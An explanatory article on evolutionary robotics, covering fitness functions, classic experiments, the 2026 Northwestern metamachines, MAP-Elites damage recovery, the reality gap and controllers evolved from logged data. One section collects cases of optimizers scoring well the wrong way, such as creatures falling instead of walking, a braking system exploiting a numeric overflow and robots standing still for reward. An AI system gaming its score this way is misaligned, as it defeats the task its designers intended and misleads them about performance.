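# Evolutionary robotics and controllers evolved from recorded data: what they can do and where they stop

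## What is evolutionary robotics, and how does it work?

Evolutionary robotics is a branch of robotics in which a computer designs robots, or parts of robots, by repeated variation and selection. An engineer decides how to score a robot's behaviour. A program then generates a population of candidate designs, scores each one, discards the poor ones, makes altered copies of the good ones and repeats the process. The field took shape in the early 1990s. Engineers use it to build machines, and biologists use it to study how traits such as communication and cooperation evolve. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field's first two decades, emphasizes that the method can shape a robot's body, sensors and control together, whereas most of robotics treats them one at a time.

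### The vocabulary

A robot here is a machine with sensors, motors and a controller. The controller, which many researchers call a "policy", is the rule or program that turns sensor readings into actions. It can be as simple as one multiplication. For example, a wheeled robot might measure how far it has drifted from the middle of a corridor and steer back by k times that distance. Engineers call k a gain, and choosing the controller means choosing k. More often the controller is an artificial neural network, made of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result, so the choice is of many weights instead of one gain.

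The evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches through encoded descriptions of candidates, such as lists of weights. Each description is a genotype, and the phenotype is the robot or behaviour that results from building or running it. A fitness function gives the behaviour a numerical score, and selection uses these scores to decide which candidates leave offspring. Variation operators produce new genotypes. Mutation randomly changes one genotype, while recombination, or crossover, combines parts of two.

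### One generation, step by step

According to the review, the program scores a candidate in four steps. It translates the genotype into a phenotype, places the robot in its environment, observes its behaviour for a while, and computes a fitness value from those observations. The program then picks parents by fitness, applies the variation operators to them, and scores the offspring in the same way. The first generation is usually random. The loop ends after a set number of evaluations or when a candidate reaches a threshold the engineer chose.

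The one-gain controller is simple enough to evolve by hand. In this example, the ideal gain is 3, which the algorithm is not given, and the fitness of a candidate gain k is −(k − 3)², so candidates further from 3 score worse. The algorithm starts with k = 0, 1, 4 and 6, which score −9, −4, −1 and −9. It keeps the best two, 1 and 4, and mutates each by adding and subtracting 0.5. (Real algorithms mutate at random, but fixed steps make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The offspring are 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which score −6.25, −2.25, −0.25 and −2.25. In one generation, the best score has risen from −1 to −0.25, and no step required any knowledge of steering.

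One more generation reaches a gain of 3, because 3.5 − 0.5 is 3, and this scores 0. A square is never negative, so −(k − 3)² is never positive, and neither a larger population nor more generations can raise the best score above 0. The fitness function sets that maximum, but the variation operator can keep the search from reaching it. If the ideal gain were 3.2, candidates that start at whole numbers and change in steps of 0.5 would get no closer than 3, which would score −0.04. The genotype also limits what the search can find. If it encodes only one number, the search can't produce a controller with memory, even if memory would help in the corridor.

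Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the same kind of loop on a physical robot. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled disc 55 millimetres across with eight infrared proximity sensors, in a looping corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide. Each of the 80 genotypes in the population was a list of numbers, one for every connection weight and threshold in a small neural network that connected the sensors to the wheels.

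In each generation, a workstation decoded the first genotype into a network, connected the network to the robot's sensors and motors, and recorded the score while the robot drove for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each, or 24 seconds. The workstation then drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds, so that the next candidate would not inherit a good or bad starting position, and loaded the second genotype. Testing 80 candidates took about 39 minutes. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada describe how the program then bred the next generation. It copied each genotype a number of times that depended on its fitness, paired the copies at random, swapped the tails of some pairs at a random cut point, and added small random numbers to some of the values. The resulting genotypes replaced the entire old population.

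The score at each moment was

$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

with V, Δv and i each running from 0 to 1. V measures the average speed of the wheels, Δv the difference between their signed speeds, and i the activity of the most strongly stimulated proximity sensor. The factors multiply, so a candidate has to do tolerably on all three. Speed earns nothing for a robot that spins on the spot, which is how most candidates in the early generations spent their time, and a robot that creeps along safely earns very little.

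Designing such a formula takes a good deal of human judgement. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as the review, classify fitness functions using a scheme from Floreano and Urzelai. A function may measure the workings of a behaviour, such as wheel speed, or its effects, such as distance covered. It may use only what the robot can sense, or it may need an outside observer. It may spell out many requirements or few. The corridor formula measures workings, spells out three requirements and uses on-board readings, so the robot could run for days without anyone there to score it.

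### Three families of algorithm

A genetic algorithm, which Floreano and Mondada used, keeps a population of strings of bits or numbers and relies on both recombination and mutation. Genetic programming applies the loop to formulas or programs, usually stored as trees so that recombination can swap branches between programs. An evolution strategy randomly perturbs a vector of numbers and moves towards the perturbations that score well. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began work on evolution strategies in Germany in the 1960s, on problems in fluid dynamics. At first they threw dice to choose the mutations. The one-gain example, which uses mutation but no recombination, is closest to an evolution strategy. By the 1990s the families had become less distinct.

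### What evolves, and where the scores come from

Most projects evolve only a controller, for a robot whose body people have already designed. Some evolve the body, and a few evolve both at once. The argument for evolving both is that the body determines how hard the robot is to control, so designing the body first settles much of what the controller must do. The review compares two ways of grasping an object. A robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom (20 independent ways to move) is hard to control, while a gripper made from a vacuum pump and an elastic membrane full of grains has one degree of freedom and is easy to control.

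Neural networks became the usual choice of controller partly because they can approximate almost any relation between sensor readings and motor commands. Floreano and Mondada give a second reason, which is that a small change in a network's weights usually makes a small change in behaviour. Selection depends on this because if every mutation changed behaviour drastically, a parent's good score would not predict its offspring's, and the search would be no better than guessing.

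A controller's score can come from a simulator, the real robot, or a model fitted to data about the robot. Simulation is the most common because it is usually faster and doesn't wear out the robot. Its weakness is the reality gap, the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a real robot. Scoring on the real robot avoids this gap but takes time. Silva and colleagues describe how, in 1992, Lewis and his co-workers loaded each controller onto a six-legged robot and had a person watch and score every trial. In 1994, Nolfi's group combined the two approaches, evolving controllers in simulation and then continuing for a few generations on the real robot if performance dropped.

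In work published in 2006, for example, Bongard and colleagues used a fitted model to evolve a way of walking for a four-legged robot. They ran three evolutionary algorithms. One evolved simulators to match the real environment more closely, another evolved exploratory movements that the robot carried out to collect new data, and a third used the best simulator to evolve the gait. The same procedure could produce a new gait after a leg was damaged. When a controller is evolved purely from recorded data, meaning logs collected before the search began, the robot makes no such exploratory movements.

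### From virtual creatures to printed robots

Alan Turing discussed evolutionary search in 1950, and in 1984 the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg imagined evolving robots as a thought experiment. In the best-known early demonstration, in 1994, Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Each genotype was a graph that worked like instructions for growing a body, so one description of a flipper and its local circuitry could be used four times on the same creature. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each round. Within 50 to 100 generations, some paddled or swam like snakes, and others shuffled or hopped across land.

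The evolved creatures also exploited whatever the simulation allowed. A tall creature could score well at "walking" by falling over, because the fitness function measured speed and toppling is fast. Sims therefore let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed. His page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, presents outtakes that show what he calls "unexpected methods of cheating".

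Wheeled-robot experiments in the same years ran the evolutionary loop on physical robots instead of in a simulator. Floreano and Mondada's robots drove smoothly through a corridor without collisions by about the 50th generation. Nobody had designed two features of their behaviour. The Khepera's round body can roll equally well either way, yet in every run the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front, because those that led with the two-sensor side got stuck in corners. Their speed also levelled off at 48 millimetres per second, although the motors could reach 80, and extending the run to 200 generations did not change this. Floreano and Mondada attributed the limit to the sensors, which updated only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed the robot would cover 24 millimetres between readings, in a corridor that left it between 25 and 65 millimetres to spare. That explanation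 is plausible, but testing it would have required a run with faster sensors.

In their next experiment, Floreano and Mondada gave the Khepera a simulated battery that lasted about 20 seconds. They placed a lamp over a black patch in one corner of an arena and recharged the battery whenever the robot crossed the patch. With the real battery, they estimated, the run would have taken about six years. They dropped the term for straight driving from the fitness function and added nothing about the charger, but a robot that recharged lived longer and so had more time to collect points. After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best controller roamed the arena and returned to the patch when about a tenth of its charge remained. The theoretical maximum fitness was 1, but the robot's feasible speed and the arena limited it to about 0.7 in practice. The task was much harder with small obstacles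 in the arena. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots found the charger from only a very few starting positions, and Floreano and Mondada acknowledged that this raises a serious question about harsher environments.

In both experiments, people had built the body. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved the body as well and then had a machine make it. Their system, GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics), began with 200 machines that had no bars or neurons. Mutations could add or remove a bar or a neuron, split a bar in two, change a length or a connection weight, or attach a neuron to a bar, which turned the bar into an actuator that lengthened and shortened. GOLEM did not use recombination. Fitness was the net distance that the machine's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. Typically, nothing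 moved for several tens of generations, because a network with a changing output first had to form and connect to an actuator. The runs lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 evaluations.

Lipson and Pollack then built three of the winners. A program turned the stick figures into solid parts, a 3D printer made each body in one piece, including the joints, and people snapped in the motors. Printing took between 12 and 22 hours per robot, so the evolution had to happen in simulation. Even at 12 hours each, printing 100,000 bodies would take one printer more than a century.

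| Machine | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance when built, corrected for scale (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

All three robots moved, and by the same mechanical principles as their simulated originals. The tetrahedron travelled almost exactly as far as predicted, but the other two covered well under half their predicted distances because their limbs slipped on a floor that the simulator had modelled badly. The robot with the lowest simulated score travelled furthest in reality. Three robots are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that a fitness value describes performance only in the environment where it was measured.

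Lipson and Pollack also considered what might come after their three crawling machines. They wrote that many further steps lay between this technology and anything dangerous, but that advances in fabrication and simulation might one day open the way to the self-sustaining progress that the roboticist Hans Moravec had called "escape velocity". The word "evolution" can make such progress seem more likely, because biological evolution has run for billions of years and produced humans. But the one-gain search was also evolutionary, and it was over in two generations. Calling a system evolutionary means that something varies its candidates and that some of them leave more offspring than others. That its capability rises without a ceiling and that it is capable of open-ended evolution, the continual production of significant new forms, are two further and distinct claims.

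## What can evolved robots do in the physical world?

In March 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the strongest recent demonstration of robots that their makers describe as evolved. Sam Kriegman's laboratory at Northwestern University calls them legged metamachines because each is assembled from smaller robots. They run over rough ground outdoors and right themselves when flipped over. According to the university's press release, *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), an evolutionary algorithm designed them by keeping the best bodies, discarding the weak ones, and creating new ones by combining or mutating those it kept.

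In *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) found the robots' bodies with Bayesian optimization, a statistical method, and the controllers with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller's weights by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. As they describe it, neither method mutates or recombines a population of designs.

### How the metamachines came about

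Each module has two rigid links joined at a central sphere, which holds a motor, a battery and a circuit board. A module is about half a metre long and turns around a single axis. Alone, it can roll, turn and jump. Its surface has 18 docking points, and two docks can meet in three orientations, so even a few modules fit together in a great many ways. Yu and colleagues counted 435 distinct robots with two modules. For N modules they estimated the number as

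$$\frac{864^{N-1}}{N}$$

The 864 is the product of the roughly 16 docks each module leaves free, the 18 docks on the module being added, and the three orientations. The formula divides by N because the modules are identical, so swapping two of them doesn't make a new robot. It gives 432 possible robots for two modules, close to the exact count, and about 110 billion for five.

There are far too many possible designs to simulate them all. Yu and colleagues generated 500,000 random designs, each with two to five modules, and used them to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a description and the other reconstructs it. The autoencoder reduced each design from 304 numbers to eight, and the researchers searched over those eight.

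Bayesian optimization proposed a set of eight numbers, the autoencoder turned them into a body, and reinforcement learning trained that body to walk in a simulator. The body's score was its average reward over the last tenth of the training episodes. After each score, the optimizer updated a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried bodies, and used the model to pick the next body. The 500,000 random designs served only to train the autoencoder. Yu and colleagues do not state how many bodies they trained and scored.

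In the press release, Kriegman says that his team simulated "the Darwinian process of mutation and selection". This is loosely true, since the search proposed bodies, scored them and kept the best. But an evolutionary algorithm makes new candidates by altering old ones, while the team used Bayesian optimization, in which a model fitted to all the scores so far determines what to try next. The metamachines are therefore good evidence that automated search can design a body that works outdoors, but not evidence about mutation and selection.

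| Part of the metamachine project | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Modules, docks, motors, batteries, electronics | People designed or bought them; 3D printers made the links and shells |
| Arrangement of the modules | Bayesian optimization in simulation |
| Starting pose | Random sampling of poses, scored in simulation |
| Walking, self-righting and jump-turn controllers | Reinforcement learning in simulation |
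| Controller for damaged robots | Reinforcement learning, then a network trained on the resulting records |
| Assembly | People |

Yu and colleagues ran the search 12 times, six times on the compressed descriptions and six on the raw ones, and every run found a body that outscored their hand-designed quadruped in simulation. The compressed descriptions gave better results on average, but an encoding that makes a search easier can also exclude good designs. When Yu and colleagues passed their own quadruped through the autoencoder, it came back with its front legs shifted backwards, a longer spine and only one hind leg. They found no set of eight numbers that produced the original.

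People steered the search in other ways too. The three-module robot came from runs in which Yu and colleagues discarded any body with more than one unpaired leg and required every sphere to start off the floor. The reward for walking forward at speed v, in metres per second, was

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(0.6-v)^2}{0.15}\right)$$

A robot moving at 0.6 metres per second earns the maximum of 1, while one standing still or moving at 1.2 metres per second earns about 0.09. This term therefore gave no advantage to bodies that could walk faster than 0.6 metres per second, however many the optimizer tried.

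### Outdoor trials and damage tests

Yu and colleagues built three robots from the search's results, with three, four and five modules. With controllers trained entirely in simulation, the robots crossed sand, mud, grass, tree roots, plant litter, mulch, gravel, bricks and concrete. They had no cameras, and the controller used only internal measurements such as body tilt and joint angles. Each module has a processor capable of running the controller, but Yu and colleagues ran it on a separate computer that sent commands over WiFi 20 times a second.

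Each skill had its own controller. When the robot detected that it had fallen, the system switched to a self-righting controller for a fixed time of 1.5 to 5 seconds, depending on the body, and then went back to walking. A person gave the command to jump. A single module didn't need to learn to jump, because random joint movements were enough.

The physical damage tests used the hand-designed quadruped rather than a body found by the search. Yu and colleagues first trained specialist controllers for the intact robot and for several patterns of missing legs. They then used these specialists to train one controller that could cope with many injuries. They recorded about 360 million time steps of the specialists' sensor readings and actions, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the right action from the previous 60 steps, or three seconds.

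In training, the simulated robot had lost only whole legs. To test the new controller, Yu and colleagues cut the simulated legs at random points, using ten sets of cuts for each pattern of missing legs and running each set five times. The new controller outperformed the original walking controller in most cases. It also nearly always did better when diagonally opposite legs were missing or a motor had failed, neither of which had occurred in training. The result is useful, but people had prepared the robot for injury in advance, and it didn't evolve a new way of walking after it was injured.

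Some press accounts went further than the press release. Kriegman had called the metamachines the first robots "to set foot outdoors after evolving inside of a computer". New Atlas reported a claim that they were the first evolved robots to leave simulation for the real world, but Lipson and Pollack had printed evolved robots in 2000. Duarte and colleagues had also tested evolved controllers outdoors in 2016, on a group of small robot boats in Lisbon (*Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*). A Live Science headline credited the metamachines with compressing billions of years of evolution into seconds, but the press release uses that phrase for the laboratory's earlier robots, which could only walk across a table.

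### Evolving on the robot itself

DyRET (Dynamic Robot for Embodied Testing), a four-legged walking robot from the University of Oslo, evolved by mutation and selection on real hardware. Motors inside its legs lengthen and shorten the thighs and shins, so an algorithm can try a new body without anyone rebuilding the robot.

Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, described each candidate with ten numbers, eight for the gait and two for the leg lengths. They evolved one set of candidates with the motors at 14.8 volts and another at 12 volts, which cut the joints' speed and torque by about a fifth. Each experiment took 192 evaluations. When they ran gaits evolved at 14.8 volts on 12 volts, the robot lost 38% of its speed and 17% of its stability. At low and moderate speeds, candidates evolved at 12 volts did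 about as well as those running at 14.8 volts, with different leg lengths and gaits. Nygaard and colleagues do not claim that evolution made up for the weaker motors at high speeds.

In their next experiment, *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2020) changed the ground instead of the motors. They evolved 18 numbers, 16 for the gait and two for the leg lengths. The thighs could grow by up to 50 millimetres and the shins by up to 100. A run had 32 generations of eight candidates, or 256 evaluations. At roughly 30 seconds each, including cooling and resetting, that comes to a little over two hours.

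Each candidate walked until it had covered a metre or ten seconds had passed. It received one score for speed, measured by motion-capture cameras, and another for stability:

$$F_{\text{stability}} = -\sum_{\text{axes}} \left(\tfrac{1}{50}\,\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{Acc}) + \mathrm{std}(\mathrm{Ang})\right)$$

Here std is the standard deviation, Acc is the body's acceleration and Ang its orientation, so a robot that shakes or tips gets a lower score. The algorithm treated speed and stability as separate scores and looked for gaits that no other gait beat on both. If one gait scores 8 for speed and −4 for stability, and another scores 5 and −2, both survive, because the first is faster and the second is steadier. A gait that scores 4 and −3 loses to the second on both measures. An engineer can then choose from a range of compromises between speed and stability.

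Nygaard and colleagues evolved robots on two surfaces and then tested them on two others. The legs and gaits that evolved on the first two surfaces showed statistically significant differences, and robots did best on new surfaces that resembled the one they had evolved on. The robots had therefore adapted to the real ground, which is the main reason to evolve them on hardware. But all four surfaces were indoor carpets, and the body could vary in only two ways.

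The experiment was so short partly because people had already solved much of the problem. Engineers wrote a gait generator that lifts the legs in a sensible order, moves every foot along the same kind of loop and leans the body away from the raised leg, and evolution adjusted the loop. In 2018 the robot also had a lower-level controller with less of this knowledge built in, but Nygaard and colleagues used it only in simulation because it needed too many evaluations to find a stable gait. Even with the gait generator, a person had to carry the robot back to the start after every trial, let it cool when a motor passed 60 °C, and discard trials that had gone wrong for reasons outside the robot's control, such as the operator tripping.

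### Building a robot from each genotype

DyRET can adjust its four legs but can't add another. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British and Dutch universities, aimed to build a new physical robot from each selected genotype. In *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, Hale, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) describe how a 3D printer makes a plastic skeleton in the shape the genotype specifies. A robot arm then attaches ready-made "organs", such as wheels, sensors and a head containing the electronics. The new robot practises controlling its body before it is evaluated, because recombination can give it a body unlike either parent's, and an inherited controller may not fit.

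This automates more of the process than Lipson and Pollack did, since people had to snap the motors into their printed robots by hand. But the robots don't reproduce as animals do, because a central facility builds the offspring, which gives people a single place to stop the process. The robots' genotypes describe how to shape a skeleton and where to put the organs, but contain no instructions for making a motor, battery or processor. People supply these parts, along with the printer, plastic and electricity.

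The metamachines depend on people in the same way. Their modules contain a commercial microcontroller and a commercial motion sensor on a custom circuit board, and people bolt the modules together. In all of these projects, the search arranges or adjusts parts whose capabilities people have already fixed. For example, better motors would make DyRET faster, but the search cannot produce them.

### MAP-Elites and recovery from damage

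Most evolutionary algorithms try to find one very good candidate. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), instead keeps the best candidate it has found for each kind of behaviour. The engineer first chooses some features that describe behaviour and divides their possible values into cells, like the squares of a map. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

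1. Pick a candidate from the map at random and mutate it.
2. Run the offspring, and record both its score and its behaviour.
3. Find the cell that matches the behaviour.
4. Put the offspring there if the cell is empty or if the offspring outscores the occupant.

Suppose a cell in MAP-Elites holds a gait that covers 20 centimetres. An offspring with the same kind of gait that covers 25 centimetres replaces it. An offspring that hops on three legs and covers only 10 centimetres would probably die out under ordinary selection, but in MAP-Elites it survives if no other three-legged hopper has done better.

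A slow hopping gait becomes useful when a robot loses a leg. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries it had never experienced. Each gait was described by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground, with five levels per foot, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Some 40 million simulated evaluations filled about 13,000 of them. At DyRET's pace of 30 seconds per trial, that many evaluations on a real robot would have taken 38 years.

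All those simulations used an intact robot. After the real robot was damaged, it tried the gait with the highest predicted performance in the map and measured how well it worked. If the gait did badly, Bayesian optimization lowered the predictions for similar gaits and chose a different gait to try next. The trials stopped once a gait performed at least 90% as well as the best prediction for any untried gait. The robot found a working gait in under two minutes after each of five kinds of damage, including a missing leg. A robot arm adapted to 14 kinds of joint damage in the same way.

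Evolution built the map of gaits slowly, before the injury, and Bayesian optimization searched it quickly afterward. The robot didn't need to diagnose what had broken, and nobody had to list the possible injuries beforehand, whereas Yu and colleagues trained their quadruped on specific amputations. However, the method can only choose gaits that are in the map or close to them, so it helps little if none of those suits the damaged body.

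Later work dealt with practical problems. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2018), Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret had a damaged six-legged robot keep learning on its way to a goal, so nobody had to return it to a starting point after each trial. In *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites* (2021), Nilsson and Cully combined random variation with reinforcement learning updates, because mutation alone works poorly on the thousands of weights in a large neural network.

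### The reality gap and its remedies

The map in Cully's experiment and the metamachines' controllers both came from simulation, so both had to work despite the reality gap, the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the physical world. Lipson and Pollack's three printed robots fell short of the distances predicted in simulation by amounts ranging from almost nothing to nearly three-quarters.

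Selection tends to widen the gap between simulation and reality. Suppose two gaits would each carry a real robot 20 centimetres. The simulator correctly predicts 20 for the first, but an error in its friction model makes it predict 35 for the second, so selection picks the second. With thousands of candidates, the winner is likely to be one that benefits from a simulator error, and further mutations may exploit the same error more thoroughly. Selection can exploit errors in a learned model of the robot just as easily.

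Adding noise is the oldest of the common remedies. If the simulated sensors and motors are slightly unreliable, a gait that depends on an exact value will often fail and receive a poor average score. Randomizing the simulator applies the same idea to its physics. Yu and colleagues trained their single modules with a different set of physical properties in each episode. The total mass varied by up to 30% in either direction, the friction coefficient ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, and the length of each link ranged from 22 to 28 centimetres. Half of the time, the simulated module carried out its previous command instead of its current one, to imitate the delay of the WiFi connection.

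If conditions are randomized too much at the start of training, a robot may just learn to stand still, which is safe on any surface. Yu and colleagues therefore trained their multi-module robots in two stages. They varied mass by 10% in the first stage and by 20% in the second, which also had more slippery floors.

Engineers can also make transferability part of the score. They test a few candidates on the real robot, model how inaccurate the simulator is for different kinds of behaviour, and favour candidates with a small predicted error. Nygaard and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that the search may drift towards slow, simple movements because these are easy to simulate, and miss a good gait that depends on momentum or slipping.

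Evolving on the robot itself removes the gap between simulation and reality, but it takes time and wears the robot. In 2020 Nygaard and colleagues thought that the other remedies had not kept up with the complexity of the terrain that robots now face. The metamachines have since weakened that argument, because a randomized simulator was enough to prepare them for nine kinds of ground, several of which would be hard to model accurately. But their controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that an evolutionary algorithm would have done as well with the same simulator.

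### Getting a good score the wrong way

A high score can also mislead when the simulator is accurate, because the fitness function may reward something its author did not intend. Sims met this problem in 1994 with the tall creatures that fell over instead of walking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many more cases from researchers.

In one case, from the work on the six-legged robot, the researchers had a cell in their map for gaits in which no foot touches the ground, and they expected it to stay empty. Evolution filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulator was working correctly, but the researchers had measured contact by the feet and assumed that a robot couldn't walk without it.

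In the 1990s, Robert Feldt was evolving a system to brake aircraft as they landed. The fitness function penalized large forces on the aircraft. Some candidates braked so violently that the force was too large a number for the computer to store. The program recorded it as zero, so these candidates received perfect scores even though they would have destroyed the aircraft.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues rewarded their robots for moving forward and for not turning, so a robot could earn the second reward by standing still. With a weight of 0.8 on forward motion and 0.2 on keeping straight, standing still earns 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2, or about 0.27 out of a possible 1. If the second weight is 0.4, it earns about 0.47 out of 1.2, which is a larger share of the maximum. Some designs got stuck standing still, so they started with the lower weight and raised it to 0.4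 halfway through training, once the robot had learned to walk.

Testing on a real robot would have caught Feldt's error, since the force in a real cable does not reset to zero under a large load. But it does not correct for a badly chosen score. Nygaard and colleagues selected DyRET for both stability and speed. Selecting only for stability would have produced a robot that barely moved, whether in a simulator or on a real carpet, and selecting only for speed would have produced robots close to falling over.

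### Jobs, and Unitree's "self-evolving" robots

Almost everything evolved controllers have done on physical robots is movement. They have steered wheeled robots along corridors and back to a charger, made printed machines crawl and four-legged robots walk, and kept small groups of boats together. Object-handling tasks have been rarer and simpler. In the damage experiments by Cully and colleagues, a robot arm had to drop a ball into a bin. None of these robots can tidy a room, assemble a product or repair itself with new parts, and none chose its own task.

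Companies that want robots to do such jobs have begun to use evolutionary terms. In October 2026 Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, announced Unitree Rehearsal, a "self-evolving" system for developing humanoid robots. According to Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides*, AI agents search for research papers and write control code based on them. The system tests the code and trains it in simulation, and the best results go on to real robots after a check. A separate system then scores the outcome for the next round, with human help where necessary.

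The loop includes selection, since only the best results move on. Neither Xataka nor TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026) mentions a population, mutation or recombination. The system would count as an evolutionary algorithm, with a language model as its variation operator, if the agents write each new program by editing the programs that scored best, but not if they start afresh from another research paper. From what Unitree has disclosed, "self-evolving" means that software takes over part of its engineers' work, not that the robots reproduce or redesign their own bodies.

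Humans will still give feedback and assess the robots' performance, according to TechRadar, although it also writes that the robots will improve "without any input from human engineers". Xataka regards the announcement as closer to a proof of concept, because Unitree has yet to show how efficient the method is or how well the skills transfer to the real world. Wang said that current AI models plan and navigate well but still make mistakes when a robot has to handle objects.

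In Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Wang also says that automated self-improvement has progressed more slowly in robotics than in large AI models, where systems can collect data, train and evaluate themselves with less human help. He expects the loop to accelerate "like a snowball" and says that Unitree could afford to use 10,000 robots for testing. That would ease the shortage of real-world trials that limited DyRET's runs to 256 evaluations. People would still have to build the robots and decide what counts as a good result.

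## How is a controller evolved from recorded data?

DyRET's operators could let a bad gait fail on a carpet and carry the robot back to the start. The operator of a gas turbine can't experiment like that, because a single bad trial might damage the machine, but does have years of logs of sensor readings, the controller's actions and what happened next. Evolving a controller from recorded data means using such logs to help score the candidates, so that none of them runs on the machine until the search is over.

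Researchers use similar words for three different tasks. Suppose the corridor robot from the one-gain example, whose ideal gain is 3, drove for a day with a gain of 1 while a computer logged its sensor readings and wheel speeds. An engineer who wants to improve on the logged operation has to find the gain of 3, which the robot never used. An observer who wants to infer the robot's rule has to recover the gain of 1, even though it is poor. A robot that models its own body from the log needs a description of itself, such as how sharply it turns when one wheel runs faster than the other, rather than either gain.

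### Genetic programming from logged transitions

*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) describes a way to improve on the operation recorded in a machine's logs. The three worked at Siemens and had wind and gas turbines in mind. On these machines, expert-designed controllers keep the basic processes stable, while higher-level decisions usually follow default strategies based on experience. The method evolves a formula to make those higher-level decisions.

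Evolving a controller from recorded data starts with a log of transitions, each of which records an observation, the action the controller took, the reward and the next observation. The reward is a number that measures how well things went at that moment, such as the negative of the fuel consumed. Any controller can produce the log, even one that acts at random, as long as it explores enough of the machine's behaviour.

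The next step is to fit a model to the recorded data. Hein and colleagues trained neural networks to predict, from the current observation and action, how much each variable would change. They used 80% of the transitions for training, 10% to pick the best version of each network, and the last 10% to test its predictions on data not used for training or selection.

A program then generates random formulas out of sensor variables, constants, arithmetic, comparisons and if-then conditions. To score one, it places the learned model in a starting state, computes the formula's action, has the model predict the next state, and repeats. The fitness of a formula π is its total predicted reward, averaged over a set S of starting states:

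$$\tilde F(\pi)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\;\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}\,\tilde r_{k+1}(s,\pi)$$

T is the number of steps, and r̃ is the reward that the model predicts for each step after starting from s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, since the predictions become less certain. (Starting states can also carry different weights. Here they all count equally.)

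The cart-pole, a standard test problem, shows how this works. A cart runs on a short track with a pole hinged to it, and the controller pushes the cart back and forth to keep the pole upright. The reward at each step is 0 while the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near the middle, −0.1 when either strays, and −1 once the pole has fallen or the cart has gone too far. Hein and colleagues summed the rewards over 100 steps, with a discount factor γ of 0.97. A formula that takes ten steps to bring the cart and pole into the target zone and keeps them there scores about −0.88. A formula that holds them in the zone for 50 steps and then drops the pole scores about −5.7, because the pole stays down and every remaining step adds a discounted −1.

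The program makes 45% of the formulas in each new generation by recombination. Another 5% are unchanged copies of successful formulas, 10% are algebraically simplified formulas, and 10% are formulas with slightly altered constants. The remaining 30% are new random formulas. Hein and colleagues chose such a high share because smaller populations with fewer new random formulas often converged too early on mediocre ones.

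One cart-pole run evolved a population of 1,000 formulas for 1,000 generations, testing each formula from 1,000 starting states in every generation. Each simulated trial lasted 2.5 seconds, so the same tests on one physical cart would take about 79 years. The run used a log of 10,000 transitions, which is a little over four minutes of operation.

Longer formulas tend to score better but are harder to read. The program measures a formula's complexity by adding up points: one for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, two for each division, and up to five for each if-then condition. It keeps the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, and an engineer chooses among them.

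### How well the formulas scored

Hein and colleagues tested the method on three simulated benchmarks. In one, mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In another, the industrial benchmark, which isn't modeled on any particular machine, the controller adjusts three settings to reduce both wear and resource use under an outside load it can't influence. Past readings matter in this benchmark, so a formula can use six readings from each of the last 30 steps, for a total of 180 inputs.

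For comparison, they trained a neural network to control each benchmark, using the same learned model. The table shows penalties, which are fitness values with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Transitions in the log | Network's penalty in the learned model | Formulas' median penalty in the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10,000 | 41.0 | 41.8, at complexity 5 or more |
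| Cart-pole | 10,000 | 27.1 | 27.5 or less, at complexity 13 or more |
| Industrial benchmark | Reported in a separate paper | 165.5 | Worse than the network's |

Counted the same way, the networks had complexities of 1,581, 2,471 and 43,617. The shortest mountain-car formula had a complexity of 1 because it was a single variable, the car's velocity. It pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is enough to reach the top, though not by the fastest route.

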